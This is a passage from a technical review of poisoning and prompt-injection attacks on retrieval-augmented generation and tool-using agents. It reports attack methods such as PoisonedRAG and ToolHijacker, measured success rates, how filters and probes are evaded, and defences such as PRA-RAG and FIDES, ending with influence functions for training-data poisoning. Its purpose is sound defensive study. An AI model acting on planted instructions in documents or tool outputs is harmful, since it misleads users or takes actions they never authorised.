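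Text seems harder to exploit this way, probably because it can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can. In the test on mixed questions, a single planted passage never reached the top ten. Hubs that target one subject are a more realistic threat to a document store. Zhang and colleagues found that corrections for natural hubs don't stop them, and according to *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026), they can evade detection methods that look at the whole collection.

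Filters can help, but they are less effective once the attacker adapts. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested one that removes passages with unnatural wording and another that removes passages with unusually long vectors. Both caught the original attack. Attacks adapted to the wording filter kept most of their success, while one adapted to the length filter still reached the top ten for 9.6% of questions.

An attacker can also get a planted passage retrieved more easily when the genuine ones rank badly. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) trained simple models to predict how often a search system would find a person, place or other subject for related queries, based on the subject's embedding. The correlation between predicted and actual rates ranged from 0.64 to 0.78 across eight systems. They studied ordinary search failures, not attacks, but the subjects a system often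 misses are sensible ones to attack first in a test.

### Changing the answer

PoisonedRAG, an attack that Wei Zou and colleagues published in 2024, adds passages that lead a model to a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. *RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) reports that it succeeded more than 90% of the time, but the success rate depends on the conditions. In *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the attack succeeded on 46% of questions from one dataset and 18% from another when about a fifth of the passages that Mistral-7B read were poisoned.

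Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, measured how the effect grows with the number of altered passages. The attacker edits passages after the search has selected them, as someone with access to a cache could, so the first stage always succeeds. The system was small enough to run on a laptop and used a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B. The model read three passages per question and was told to answer only from them or reply that it lacked the information. Fasolino altered the passages using three fixed rules that swap names (moving the Eiffel Tower to Madrid, for example), change numbers or insert a negation. The *fooled rate* is the share of correct answers that stop being correct after the edits.

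| Passages altered | Runs | Fooled rate | 95% interval | Answers that repeat a planted detail | Refusals to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 418 | 0.4% | 0% to 1.3% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 511 | 35.7% | 25.0% to 47.6% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 289 | 54.0% | 40.1% to 66.5% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 105 | 72.0% | 51.5% to 92.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The 72.0% counted as fooled includes refusals, so it mostly reflects a loss of correct answers, not a gain in false ones. Every extra passage helps an attacker who only wants to suppress the truth, but getting the model to repeat a particular falsehood worked best with two passages, because with three the model refused more often. Refusals are also an unreliable warning, since in 57.6% of the answers that repeated a planted detail, the model also declined to commit to an answer.

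**Errors in the first version.** In the first version of the paper, the baseline should have had no altered passages but had one. The program calculated the number of passages to alter as $\max(1, \lfloor 3p \rfloor)$, where $p$ is the requested share, and this is never less than one. The error was visible in the results, where two sets of answers that should have differed only by chance disagreed in 15 cases, 14 of them in the same direction. Fasolino rebuilt the experiment, generated 1,911 new answers and checked that the baseline prompts were identical. In 147 pairs of these prompts, 115 answers were correct in one set and 114 in the other.

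The first version also counted requested edits, whether or not they took place. A rule that changes numbers, for example, cannot edit a passage that has none. When Fasolino requested edits to all three passages, the number rule changed all three in 6% of runs, the name rule in 29% and the negation rule in 37%. A curve based on requested edits would therefore understate the effect of real ones, by a different amount for each rule. Fasolino withdrew an earlier ranking of the rules for this reason.

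Sorting the runs by the number of edits actually made introduces a smaller problem. Runs fall into the zero row when their passages contain nothing to edit, and such passages may also be less informative. The model refused to answer in 31.3% of those runs, compared with 12.2% when it read clean passages for all the questions. The rows therefore cover different mixes of questions, so the extra edits may not be the only cause of the differences between rows.

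The model was right 83.7% of the time with no passages and 77.6% of the time with clean ones, so clean passages lowered its accuracy by about six percentage points. Yet altering a single passage was enough to spoil more than a third of the correct answers. A team that saw only the two accuracy figures might miss this and conclude that the passages hardly matter.

The six points do not come from a clean comparison, because the instructions also differed. Fasolino told the model to use its own knowledge when it had no passages and forbade this when it had some. Another control kept the usual instruction but supplied three true passages on unrelated topics, and the model refused to answer in all 147 runs. The model therefore seems to depend completely on its passages if the baseline is unrelated passages, whereas the passages seem to make little difference if the baseline is no passages at all.

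The study is small, covering one model, one search system and 37 distinct questions about well-known facts. No person checked the automatic scoring, and Fasolino wrote ten of the passages. The fixed rules sometimes produced absurd claims, such as an Eiffel Tower in "Madrid, Germany", which may have made the passages easier for the model to reject. An attacker who wrote consistent passages could fool the model more often, so the fooled rates are lower bounds on the worst case for each number of passages.

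### Random errors and crafted documents

Random errors do much less harm. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, replaced each retrieved passage with a random one from the collection with a probability of 10%, 20% or 30%. As that probability rose, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 42.1% to 37.3% to 33.9%, averaged over four configurations and 500 questions.

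At the lowest noise level, the right source was among the retrieved passages for 71.1% of questions. If each question has one right passage and noise replaces it with probability $p$, it survives with probability $1 - p$, so the figure should drop to 63.2% and then 55.3% as noise increases. Muthyam measured 63.9% and 56.1%, close to these predictions. Random replacement mainly does harm by removing the right passage, but a crafted passage can do harm while the right one is still there.

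Yang and colleagues compared several kinds of damage under the same conditions. They took multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects and had a language model write a short article containing each correct answer, along with 12 damaged versions of each article. They asked five models 700 of the questions, restricting the search to articles with one kind of damage at a time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three levels of severity for each kind of damage.

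| Model | No documents | Clean documents | Uninformative filler | Plausible false answer | Contradiction | Clean and damaged mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 98.2 | 52.2 | 51.0 | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 74.7 | 89.2 | 95.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 98.9 | 50.4 | 65.0 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 29.9 | 42.1 | 81.6 |
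| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 94.0 | 27.2 | 31.7 | 74.7 |

Filler lowered every model's score by less than five points, while plausible false answers lowered scores by 25 to 71 points. The last column is the most likely to mislead a buyer, because the mixed condition sounds like a more severe test than it is. Damaged documents made up about 79% of what the models read in that condition, but Qwen3-32B scored 81.6%, compared with 29.9% when it read only false answers.

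For four of the five models, moderate contradictions did more harm than obvious ones. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, scored 41.1% with moderate contradictions and 56.1% with obvious ones. The model that wrote the documents also set the severity levels, so the pattern may partly reflect its writing. Even so, a tester who only tries the most extreme version of an error may miss the most damaging version.

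None of those documents came from a search for the most harmful text. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) came closer to simulating an attacker by using documents written to promote false health claims. They gave a model one document at a time and recorded how often the model's answer agreed with the medical evidence. These are the results for GPT-4.1 with neutrally worded questions.

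| Document in the prompt | General health, 27 questions | COVID-19, 22 questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 86.3% |
| Helpful page written by people | 98.2% | 95.3% |
| Harmful page written by people | 37.7% | 70.3% |
| Helpful page with its facts inverted by software | 34.5% | 78.8% |
| Page written by software to support the false claim | 4.4% | 19.2% |

On general health, a helpful page added 9 points and the worst kind of page removed 84. When shown that worst kind of page, GPT-5, the newest model in the study, agreed with the evidence on general health only 2.6% of the time, no better than GPT-4.1. On COVID-19, GPT-5 agreed with the evidence 31.1% of the time, compared with 19.2% for GPT-4.1. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that the models resisted false claims about COVID-19 better because developers had paid it more attention.

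Showing the model only one page favours the attacker, because the model has no other evidence. When Amirshahi and colleagues added one helpful page to one of the worst kind, agreement on general health questions worded in line with the truth rose from 1.7% to between 39% and 45%, depending on the order of the pages. With eight helpful extracts and two crafted ones, agreement was often 100%. With two helpful extracts and eight crafted ones of the worst kind, it fell to 4%. GPT-4.1 seems to have followed the majority, so an attacker would need more than two of the ten places.

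An attacker may not find it difficult to get crafted documents into those places. When a standard ranking model chose the ten extracts from the whole collection, over 90% of them were crafted, and agreement fell to 13.0% on general health and 24.9% on COVID-19. That test favoured the attacker, because 77% to 79% of the documents in the collection were crafted. A real attacker would start with a much smaller share, but the attack on web passages shows that ten documents among millions can be enough.

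### Aggregation with a guarantee

If genuine passages usually outnumber planted ones, a system can use that majority to limit the damage. RobustRAG, which Chong Xiang and colleagues published in 2024, has the model respond to each passage separately and then combines the responses. One corrupted passage can then affect only one response, as the vote-margin certificate requires.

Tan and colleagues designed PRA-RAG to avoid generating so many responses. It works as follows.

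1. Retrieve $K$ passages, slightly more than the model needs.
2. List every possible subset of $n$ passages and represent each subset by the embeddings of its members.
3. Find the subset at the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of all the subsets.
4. Give the language model a weighted average of the embeddings in that subset.

The method relies on a majority of the subsets being free of poison. With $\varepsilon$ poisoned passages, this requires

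$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}.$$

The main experiments use eight passages and subsets of three, which makes 56 subsets. One poisoned passage leaves 35 subsets clean, but two leave only 20, fewer than half, so the guarantee covers only one. Twelve passages would raise the limit to two, and 16 would raise it to three. By comparison, a unanimous vote of eight separate answers keeps its result if any three are corrupted. Tan and colleagues report a poisoning rate of 20%, which is 1.6 passages out of eight, so any run with two poisoned passages was outside the guarantee.

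Tan and colleagues find that larger subsets reduce the certified shift when one of 12 passages is poisoned. But increasing the subset size from three to four lowers the number of poisoned passages that the guarantee covers from two to one.

Another weakness of PRA-RAG's guarantee is that it limits how far the averaged embedding can move, but not whether the answer can change. For Mistral-7B on the Natural Questions dataset, the average limit under PoisonedRAG was 1.23, which is about 70° if the unit is radians, as the definition implies. Two unrelated texts would be about 90° apart if embeddings were spread evenly, so a 70° shift could replace most of the meaning. PRA-RAG therefore provides no certified flip budget for an answer, and the evidence that it protects answers comes from tests against known attacks.

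This table compares the two defences on Natural Questions, using the results that Tan and colleagues obtained with PoisonedRAG.

| Model | Defence | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 61% | 26% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | RobustRAG | 67% | 66% | 9% |
| Mistral-7B | PRA-RAG | 60% | 62% | 1% |
| Vicuna-7B | None | 67% | 31% | 45% |
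| Vicuna-7B | RobustRAG | 48% | 40% | 8% |
| Vicuna-7B | PRA-RAG | 53% | 49% | 1% |

The effect on accuracy depends on the model. With Vicuna-7B, RobustRAG lost 19 points on clean documents and PRA-RAG lost 14. With Mistral-7B, PRA-RAG lost one point and RobustRAG gained six. RobustRAG took 27 seconds per question, while PRA-RAG took 6. The introduction to *PRA-RAG* reports 71% accuracy with 1% attack success on the MS MARCO dataset, but in the detailed comparison, accuracy at 1% attack success is 68% for Vicuna-7B and 63% for Mistral-7B.

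The 1% attack success rate is also likely to be an underestimate, because the attacks predate the defence. An attacker who knew how PRA-RAG works could write passages close enough to the genuine ones in the embedding space to be included in the chosen subset. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks are possible.

### Attribution after an attack and before one

Attribution is more useful once a poisoned document is in the prompt. ContextCite usually ranked injected text first, as described in the section on attribution, so an investigator with a suspicious answer can start with the highest-scoring passages. The investigator should then delete the suspected document from the store and run the search again. Deleting it only from the prompt doesn't restore the genuine page it displaced, so the answer may stay wrong even if the investigator has found the poisoned document.

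Other tracing methods don't use attribution scores. RAGForensics has a language model judge the retrieved texts over several rounds and discard those that look malicious. In the comparison by Tan and colleagues, it cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG against Vicuna-7B on Natural Questions from 45% to 3%, and accuracy under attack was 58%. With Mistral-7B, accuracy was only 41% with or without an attack, so the judging model probably also discarded many useful passages.

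Ben-Tov and Sharif, Fasolino, Yang and colleagues, Amirshahi and colleagues, and Tan and colleagues all measured the effects of bad documents, but none of them first calculated attribution scores on clean passages, so their results don't directly compare context attribution with attack success. A test of whether attribution predicts attack success would score each passage in the clean prompt, replace each passage in turn with the same crafted document, and check whether the answer changes most often where the scores were highest. It would cover only the second stage, since it assumes that the document has already been retrieved.

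The closest available comparison is between whole models. Yang and colleagues found that clean documents raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 12.7 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 21.1, so Opus appears to depend more on what it retrieves. Yet plausible false answers lowered Sonnet's accuracy by 47.2 points from its level with clean documents, and Opus's by only 25.0. Across all five models, the rank correlation between the gain from clean documents and the loss from false ones is 0.5, which could easily be due to chance with so few models.

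## Tool descriptions and tool outputs

Retrieved documents only add text to a model's input, but tools also let the model send messages, change files and pay refunds. Text that an outsider plants in a tool's output can therefore cause an action as well as a wrong answer. The model also chooses tools based on their descriptions, which an outsider may have written too.

### From description to action

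Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe the loop that many agents follow.

1. Software puts the user's request into the prompt along with descriptions of the available tools. If there are many tools, a search system first picks the descriptions that best match the request.
2. The model either answers the user or requests a tool call, which names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as a parcel number.
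3. Ordinary software runs the call.
4. The software adds the result to the conversation, and the model reads the whole conversation again before choosing its next step.

Outsiders can insert text at two points in this loop. A tool's publisher writes the description that enters at step 1. Even if the publisher is honest, the result that enters at step 4 may contain text from almost anyone, such as the sender of an email, the author of a web page or the shop's courier.

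Like someone who plants a document, an attacker who publishes a tool must influence two of the agent's decisions, first to call the tool and then to do something harmful after reading the result. A tester should measure these decisions separately. An attacker who plants text in a legitimate tool's results has to influence only the second decision, because ordinary requests already lead the agent to call the tool.

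### Which tool the agent chooses

*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolHijacker, an attack that adds one malicious tool to a tool library. The attacker knows what kind of task to target, such as weather questions, but can't see the other tools, the users' wording, the search system or the model. ToolHijacker therefore builds an imitation of the whole system and searches for a description that gets the malicious tool chosen there. One part of the description is meant to get the tool into the search results, and the rest to make the model choose it.

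On the MetaTool benchmark, the malicious tool always appeared in the search results, and GPT-4o chose it 96.43% of the time. The attacker used only one tool description and never had to query the real system, relying instead on an imitation that ran a different model, Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4o is now an old model, and current ones may resist better.

Two kinds of defence did badly. With StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions separate from data, the attack still succeeded 99.71% of the time. A filter that looks for stretches of unnatural text missed 85.71% of the malicious descriptions produced by one version of the attack, at a setting that wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of harmless ones.

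A description can also make a model choose a tool without containing any instruction that a filter could detect. According to *Advertising to Agents* (2026), later attacks used attractive but valid descriptions to make models prefer malicious tools, and defences in the prompt didn't stop them. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) studies a similar attack on the choice between plausible tools for the same job. It cites a finding that how well a tool's description matches a request can strongly affect which tool a model prefers. Tool selection is supposed to depend on this match, so a defender can't just remove the effect.

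Honest publishers may make the attack easier by describing their tools badly. *Advertising to Agents* cites a survey of 856 tools that found at least one quality problem in 97.1% of the descriptions. A carefully written malicious description would face weak competition, and a filter strict enough to reject anything odd would also reject many honest tools.

Counting how often the agent chooses the malicious tool can miss some attacks. The model reads every description in its prompt, including those of tools it never calls. *ToolTweak* (2025) cites work showing that instructions in one tool's description can change how an agent uses other tools when they are connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Shi and colleagues add that a publisher on MCP can change a description after the agent has approved the tool. A tester should also check how the agent uses its other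 tools when a hostile description is in the prompt, and repeat the test when any description changes.

### What the agent does after reading the result

AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, became the standard test of instructions planted in tool results. It has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the chat service Slack. Each test plants text in data the agent will read while doing a user's task. A program then checks whether the agent completed the task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. When Costa and colleagues ran it on an undefended GPT-4o agent, 152 attacks succeeded. A filter that removed every tool the task didn't need cut this to 20.

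Automatic checks like these can miss a changed action. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, had three models regenerate single important actions from recorded runs, then replayed the rest of each run unchanged. In 23 of 78 cases, the benchmark still counted the task as complete although the regenerated action did not have the original action's effect. The model had called the right tool in 22 of those 23 cases, so a tester needs to check the arguments and effects of a call as well as the tool's name.

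Newer benchmarks report attack success by number of attempts, which gives a leverage curve. The security company Gray Swan built one with the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies. It uses a fixed set of 1,804 attacks from public competitions, which were chosen because they worked on many models. Anthropic published results from this benchmark in its September 2026 system card (a report on a model's capabilities and safety) for Claude Fable 5.1.

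| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result, 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. A rate of 0.1% is low for one target, but an attacker can send the same email to thousands of inboxes.

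**Attacks that adapt.** For coding agents, Anthropic also used an attack program from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. Gray Swan trained it on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer models. The table shows how the stronger of two versions of the program performed against models that reason before they answer. The "probes" are an extra safeguard that inspects tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them.

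| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

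For Fable 5.1, the probes stopped more than three quarters of the successful attempts but protected only two more scenarios. They help against an attacker who gets one or two attempts, but make little difference to one who gets 200. In the coding part of the fixed benchmark, attacks on the same model succeeded only 0.3% of the time after 15 attempts. The two tests used different scenarios and numbers of attempts, so adaptation doesn't explain the whole gap, but the gap fits what Nasr and colleagues found when they attacked published defences.

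Anthropic calls this test highly permissive towards the attacker, since a real attacker rarely gets to practise on the exact target. But the attack program learned from earlier models and didn't adapt to the new ones, which makes the test easier for the new models. The success rates are therefore lower bounds on what an adaptive attacker could achieve with the same scenarios and budget.

The first row of the table also mostly describes an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because a filter for cybersecurity requests diverted about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to it. Every successful attack came from the older model's responses, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging, but the filter may have diverted the most dangerous requests, so the two groups aren't comparable. The combined system is the one to test because it is what customers get.

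**Agents that operate a screen.** Results also vary with how an agent does its work. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards. Some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others, because if all had been equally easy, ten attempts would have broken 86% of them.

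Fable 5.1 did much better in Anthropic's September test of graphical interfaces, where only 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, in two different scenarios out of 14. Sonnet 5 was less robust in that test, where 2.25% of attempts against it succeeded, but it was more robust than Fable 5.1 in the coding test. A buyer should therefore look for results from the kind of work the agent will do.

### How many outcomes an attacker can force

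Success rates depend on which attacks a tester tries. *Taint tracking*, an older approach from computer security, instead identifies which values untrusted data can affect. Software marks data from outsiders and passes the mark on to every value it computes from them. Each value is either marked or unmarked, which can be too crude a distinction. For example, one program might let a customer choose among eight menu options that determine which routine runs next, while a faulty program lets the customer make it jump to any of $2^{32}$ memory addresses. Taint tracking flags both, although the faulty program gives an attacker far more control.

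James Newsome, Stephen McCamant and Dawn Song addressed this in *Measuring channel capacity to distinguish undue influence* (2009). As *Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization* (2025) summarises it, their measure is the logarithm of the number of values a variable can take. If $f(v)$ is the outcome when the attacker supplies $v$ and all other inputs stay fixed, and $R$ is the attacker's reach, the influence in bits is

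$$C = \log_2 \bigl|\{\,f(v) : v \in R\,\}\bigr|.$$

The menu gives the customer 3 bits of influence, because $2^3 = 8$, and the faulty program gives 32.

This count resembles leverage because it covers everything an attacker could choose, however unusual. *NIFuzz* (2025), which measures leaks of secret data, uses the same count and a second measure, conditional mutual information. The second measure resembles dependence because it depends on how often each value occurs. Suppose a courier's tool answers yes or no to "Was the parcel lost?", and 1% of honest answers are "yes". An honest answer carries only 0.08 bits of information on average, but an attacker who controls the answer has one bit of influence.

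The format of a tool's reply therefore limits what an attacker can pass through it. For the refund assistant, the shop could ask the courier for any of these.

| Tracking tool's reply | Possible values | Most it can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Lost in transit, yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of eight status codes | 8 | 3 bits |
| Free text, 280 characters | About $95^{280}$ | About 1,840 bits |

The actions available to the assistant also limit an attacker's influence. If the assistant can only approve or refuse a fixed refund, even the free text has at most 1 bit of influence over the decision. If the assistant also fills in the payment, with any whole number of pounds up to £1,000 and any eight-digit account number, there are $10^{11}$ possible payments, or 36.5 bits. An attacker who controls free text could in principle produce any of these payments, but one who controls only a yes-or-no reply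 could produce at most two while the other inputs stay the same.

The number of outcomes an attacker can cause is harder to define for language models, because a model that samples its answers could produce almost any text with some tiny probability. An analyst should count only outcomes that the attacker can obtain with a stated success rate. Each different outcome obtained in a test raises the lower bound on this number, while the format of the reply sets an upper bound that holds even for untried attacks. The upper bound covers only one reply, so if an agent asks ten yes-or-no questions about text the attacker wrote, the answers could lead to as many as 1,024 different outcomes.

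**Bits do not measure harm.** A single bit can authorise a payment of £180 or one of £180,000. An attacker who can choose among eight greetings for an email has 3 bits of influence but harms nobody. Clarkson and Schneider's measure of contamination has the same limitation. Counting bits helps find inputs with more influence than their job requires, but a report should also state the worst outcome the attacker can force and how much harm it would do.

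### Restricting the type and flow of tool data

Costa and colleagues built an agent called FIDES that combines taint tracking with limits on how many bits of information untrusted data can pass on. FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted. Nobody can reliably tell which part of a prompt shaped a model's answer, so once a prompt contains untrusted text, everything the model produces from it counts as untrusted. A fixed rule blocks important actions, such as payments, that come from a prompt containing untrusted text.

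With only that rule, an agent could do little after reading its first email. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results where the main model can't read them. The main model gets a label for the stored text and can pass that label to another tool. To learn something about the text, it can query a separate model, which has no tools, and restrict the answer to a type such as yes or no. The policy can then let the main model act on a yes-or-no answer but not on free text.

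One example in the paper is a request to check three emails and create a calendar event if anyone has asked for a meeting. The separate model reports only whether anyone has asked, which is 1 bit. If someone has, it also extracts the meeting details, and the software passes them to the calendar without showing them to the main model. The attacker has 1 bit of influence over whether the agent creates an event, but the event's date and guest list still come from the untrusted email, so the attacker's total influence is much larger.

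Costa and colleagues found no successful attacks in AgentDojo with the policies on. The benchmark's checker counted three against FIDES, but the researchers judged that none was a real success. Their tests excluded actions that the policies allowed and attacks that changed a text without changing what the agent did. The second group includes attacks that put a false sentence in a summary, which some users would regard as harm.

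The protection greatly reduced task completion. The first three rows of this table give the percentage of tasks GPT-4o completed when there was no attack. The last row gives the share of tasks in which the right actions depend on what a tool returns.

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with policy | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
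| FIDES, with policy | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| Tasks that depend on tool data | 5.0 | 10.0 | 43.8 | 42.9 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks on average than an ordinary agent under the same kind of policy. But it completed 34 points fewer than an ordinary agent with no policy, and a company deciding whether to adopt the design would need that figure.

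Better models should reduce part of this loss. GPT-4o often confused the labels for stored text, and OpenAI's later model o1 raised FIDES from 41% to 68% on the travel tasks. The policy causes other failures by design. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. A better model can't fix that unless someone marks the file as trusted or the policy allows an exception. The policy might allow yes-or-no answers, but the agent in these tests didn't use restricted answer types, so the results don't show how safe or useful such answers are.

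FIDES also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so its guarantee doesn't cover ToolHijacker. *A2M* (2026) shows what can happen when that assumption fails. It tests a defence modelled on FIDES against attacks by malicious tools on MCP, using GLM-4.6. In three types of attack, the agent still called the malicious tool more than 80% of the time, but the full attack succeeded in only 20.6%, 22.9% and 11.1% of runs. For each type, fewer than 30% of the runs in which the agent called the tool ended in a successful attack. A test that measured only tool choice would have missed most of the defence's benefit.

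A fourth attack was designed to run up the agent's costs. The defence reduced the average number of tool calls from 26.9 to 8.8 and the cost increase from 32-fold to 9-fold. Each extra call may look harmless by itself, so a limit on the total number of calls would help more than a rule that checks calls one at a time.

### Attribution during an attack and before one

A less restrictive approach lets the agent read everything and checks what caused each action. *CausalArmor* does this with its leave-one-out scores, treating an action as suspicious if some untrusted text supports it more than the user's request does. *AttriGuard* (2026) similarly assumes that the request normally causes the action, while tool results mainly supply evidence and details.

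However, details from a tool output can affect an agent's action more than the user's request does. Suppose a user asks an agent to send money to Alice, and the agent looks up her account number. The model can't produce the right payment without the lookup result, so that result gets a high score even though the user authorised the payment.

Ahad and colleagues tested how much this matters on 24 pairs of cases. Each pair shared the same authorised action, but the user supplied a necessary value in one case and an honest tool supplied it in the other. They rebuilt *CausalArmor*'s score from its published description and calculated a margin, the support for the user's request minus the support from untrusted text. Moving the value to the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 pairs. When a Llama model calculated the scores, the margin fell by 1.18 on average. Replacing the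 authorised action with an unauthorised one, such as paying someone else, lowered it by only another 0.53.

The attribution score responds to attacks, but no threshold separated authorised from unauthorised actions well. When Ahad and colleagues set the threshold so that no authorised action raised an alarm, it caught 25% of the unauthorised actions with Llama and 37.5% with another model, Gemma. The score shows where an action came from, but a guardrail has to check whether the user permitted it.

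Attribution can still reduce successful attacks in a complete system. Ahad and colleagues ran AttriGuard on 14 tasks with a planted instruction that conflicted with the user's. The attacker's outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without the defence and 2 of 70 with it. The planted instruction was the same in every run and nobody adapted it to the defence, so an attacker who did might succeed more often. The agent went on to do what the user wanted in 12 of the 13 cases where AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised action, but in none of the nine where it blocked an authorised one.

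A security team could decide in advance which tools to protect only if scores from clean runs predicted which tools an attacker could exploit. There appears to be no published test of whether they do.

Ahad and colleagues examined important actions in clean runs of ordinary benchmark tasks. The user's request had the most influence in 75% of cases when the user had supplied the necessary value, but in only 17% when a tool had supplied it. Clean scores can therefore identify tools that supply values such as account numbers. Anyone who can change such a value can redirect a payment without planting an instruction, so high dependence may well go with high leverage for these tools.

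A tracking message that almost never affects a refund could carry a planted instruction just as easily as an account lookup could. Clean scores will therefore probably predict attacks that falsify a value better than attacks that plant an instruction. A test should try both kinds of attack on every tool and report the results separately. Its simple baselines should include write access and what the agent can do after reading the tool's results.

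For tool choice, the nearest equivalent would be a decision margin, which is the best honest tool's lead over the runner-up in clean runs. A new tool might most easily take over tasks where this margin is narrow. But the margin compares only existing descriptions, and ToolHijacker succeeded by writing a new one.

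## Training data

Poisoned training data act on the model before anyone uses it and can affect all of its users, whereas an attacker who plants text in a tool's result has to reach the agent while it is working. It is also harder to measure how much a decision depends on one training example, because removing the example means training the model again, while removing a retrieved passage takes only one extra run.

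### Influence functions for neural networks

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, avoided the retraining by adapting the influence function from robust statistics. Training adjusts a network's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the average loss over $n$ examples, where the loss $L(z, \theta)$ measures how badly the model does on example $z$. If the weight of one example rises slightly, the loss on a test case changes at the rate

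$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z),$$

with every derivative taken at the trained parameters. The Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average loss and describes how strongly the training data as a whole resist a change of parameters in each direction. An example therefore has a large influence if it pulls hard on the parameters in a direction where the data resist little and the test case is sensitive.

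Removing an example lowers its weight from $1/n$ to zero, so the predicted change in the test loss is $-\mathcal{I}/n$. For a logistic regression on images of handwritten digits, these predictions closely matched the results of retraining. For a small neural network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 across the 100 most influential examples.

An analyst can also apply the formula to an example $z'$ that isn't in the training data. Adding it raises its weight from zero to about $1/n$, so the predicted change is $\mathcal{I}(z', z_{\text{test}})/n$. Attribution applies the formula to examples already in the data, but measuring leverage means finding the largest value over everything the attacker could add.

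The influence of existing training points can differ completely from the influence of a point an attacker adds. Suppose an analyst fits a line through the origin to 100 points at (1, 1). Every point lies exactly on the line, so each has zero influence, and removing any one leaves the slope at 1. Adding a single point at (10, −10) changes the slope to 0. The formula predicts a slope of −1 because it doesn't update $H$ to include the new point. This prediction overstates the damage, but it reveals a danger that scores for the existing points could not show.

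Koh and Liang also used influence to edit existing examples. They trained a classifier on 1,800 images to tell dogs from fish, retraining only its last layer. For each of 591 test images the model had classified correctly, they looked for changes to the training images that would reverse the answer but were too small for a person to see. Editing one training image was enough for 57% of the test images, editing two was enough for 77%, and editing ten was enough for all but one.

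Koh and Liang suggest that developers can use the size of this influence to quantify how vulnerable a model is. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they used influence to build the attack and did not check whether the test images with the highest values were the easiest to flip.

### Why the estimates can misjudge retraining

The close match with retraining did not hold for larger networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared the estimated influence of the 40 most influential training examples for a test image with the effect of retraining without them. The table gives rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss.

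| Network, from shallow to deep | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | Not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Basu and colleagues tried two test images on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, and the correlations were below 0.15 for both. The retraining, rather than the estimates, probably accounts for some of that failure. When they trained the model for two more passes over the data without removing anything, the loss on one of the test images changed by 0.679. The effect of one image in 1.2 million would be hard to detect amid changes that large.

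Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch into five parts.

1. Retraining from scratch can end at different parameters from training that continues where the model left off.
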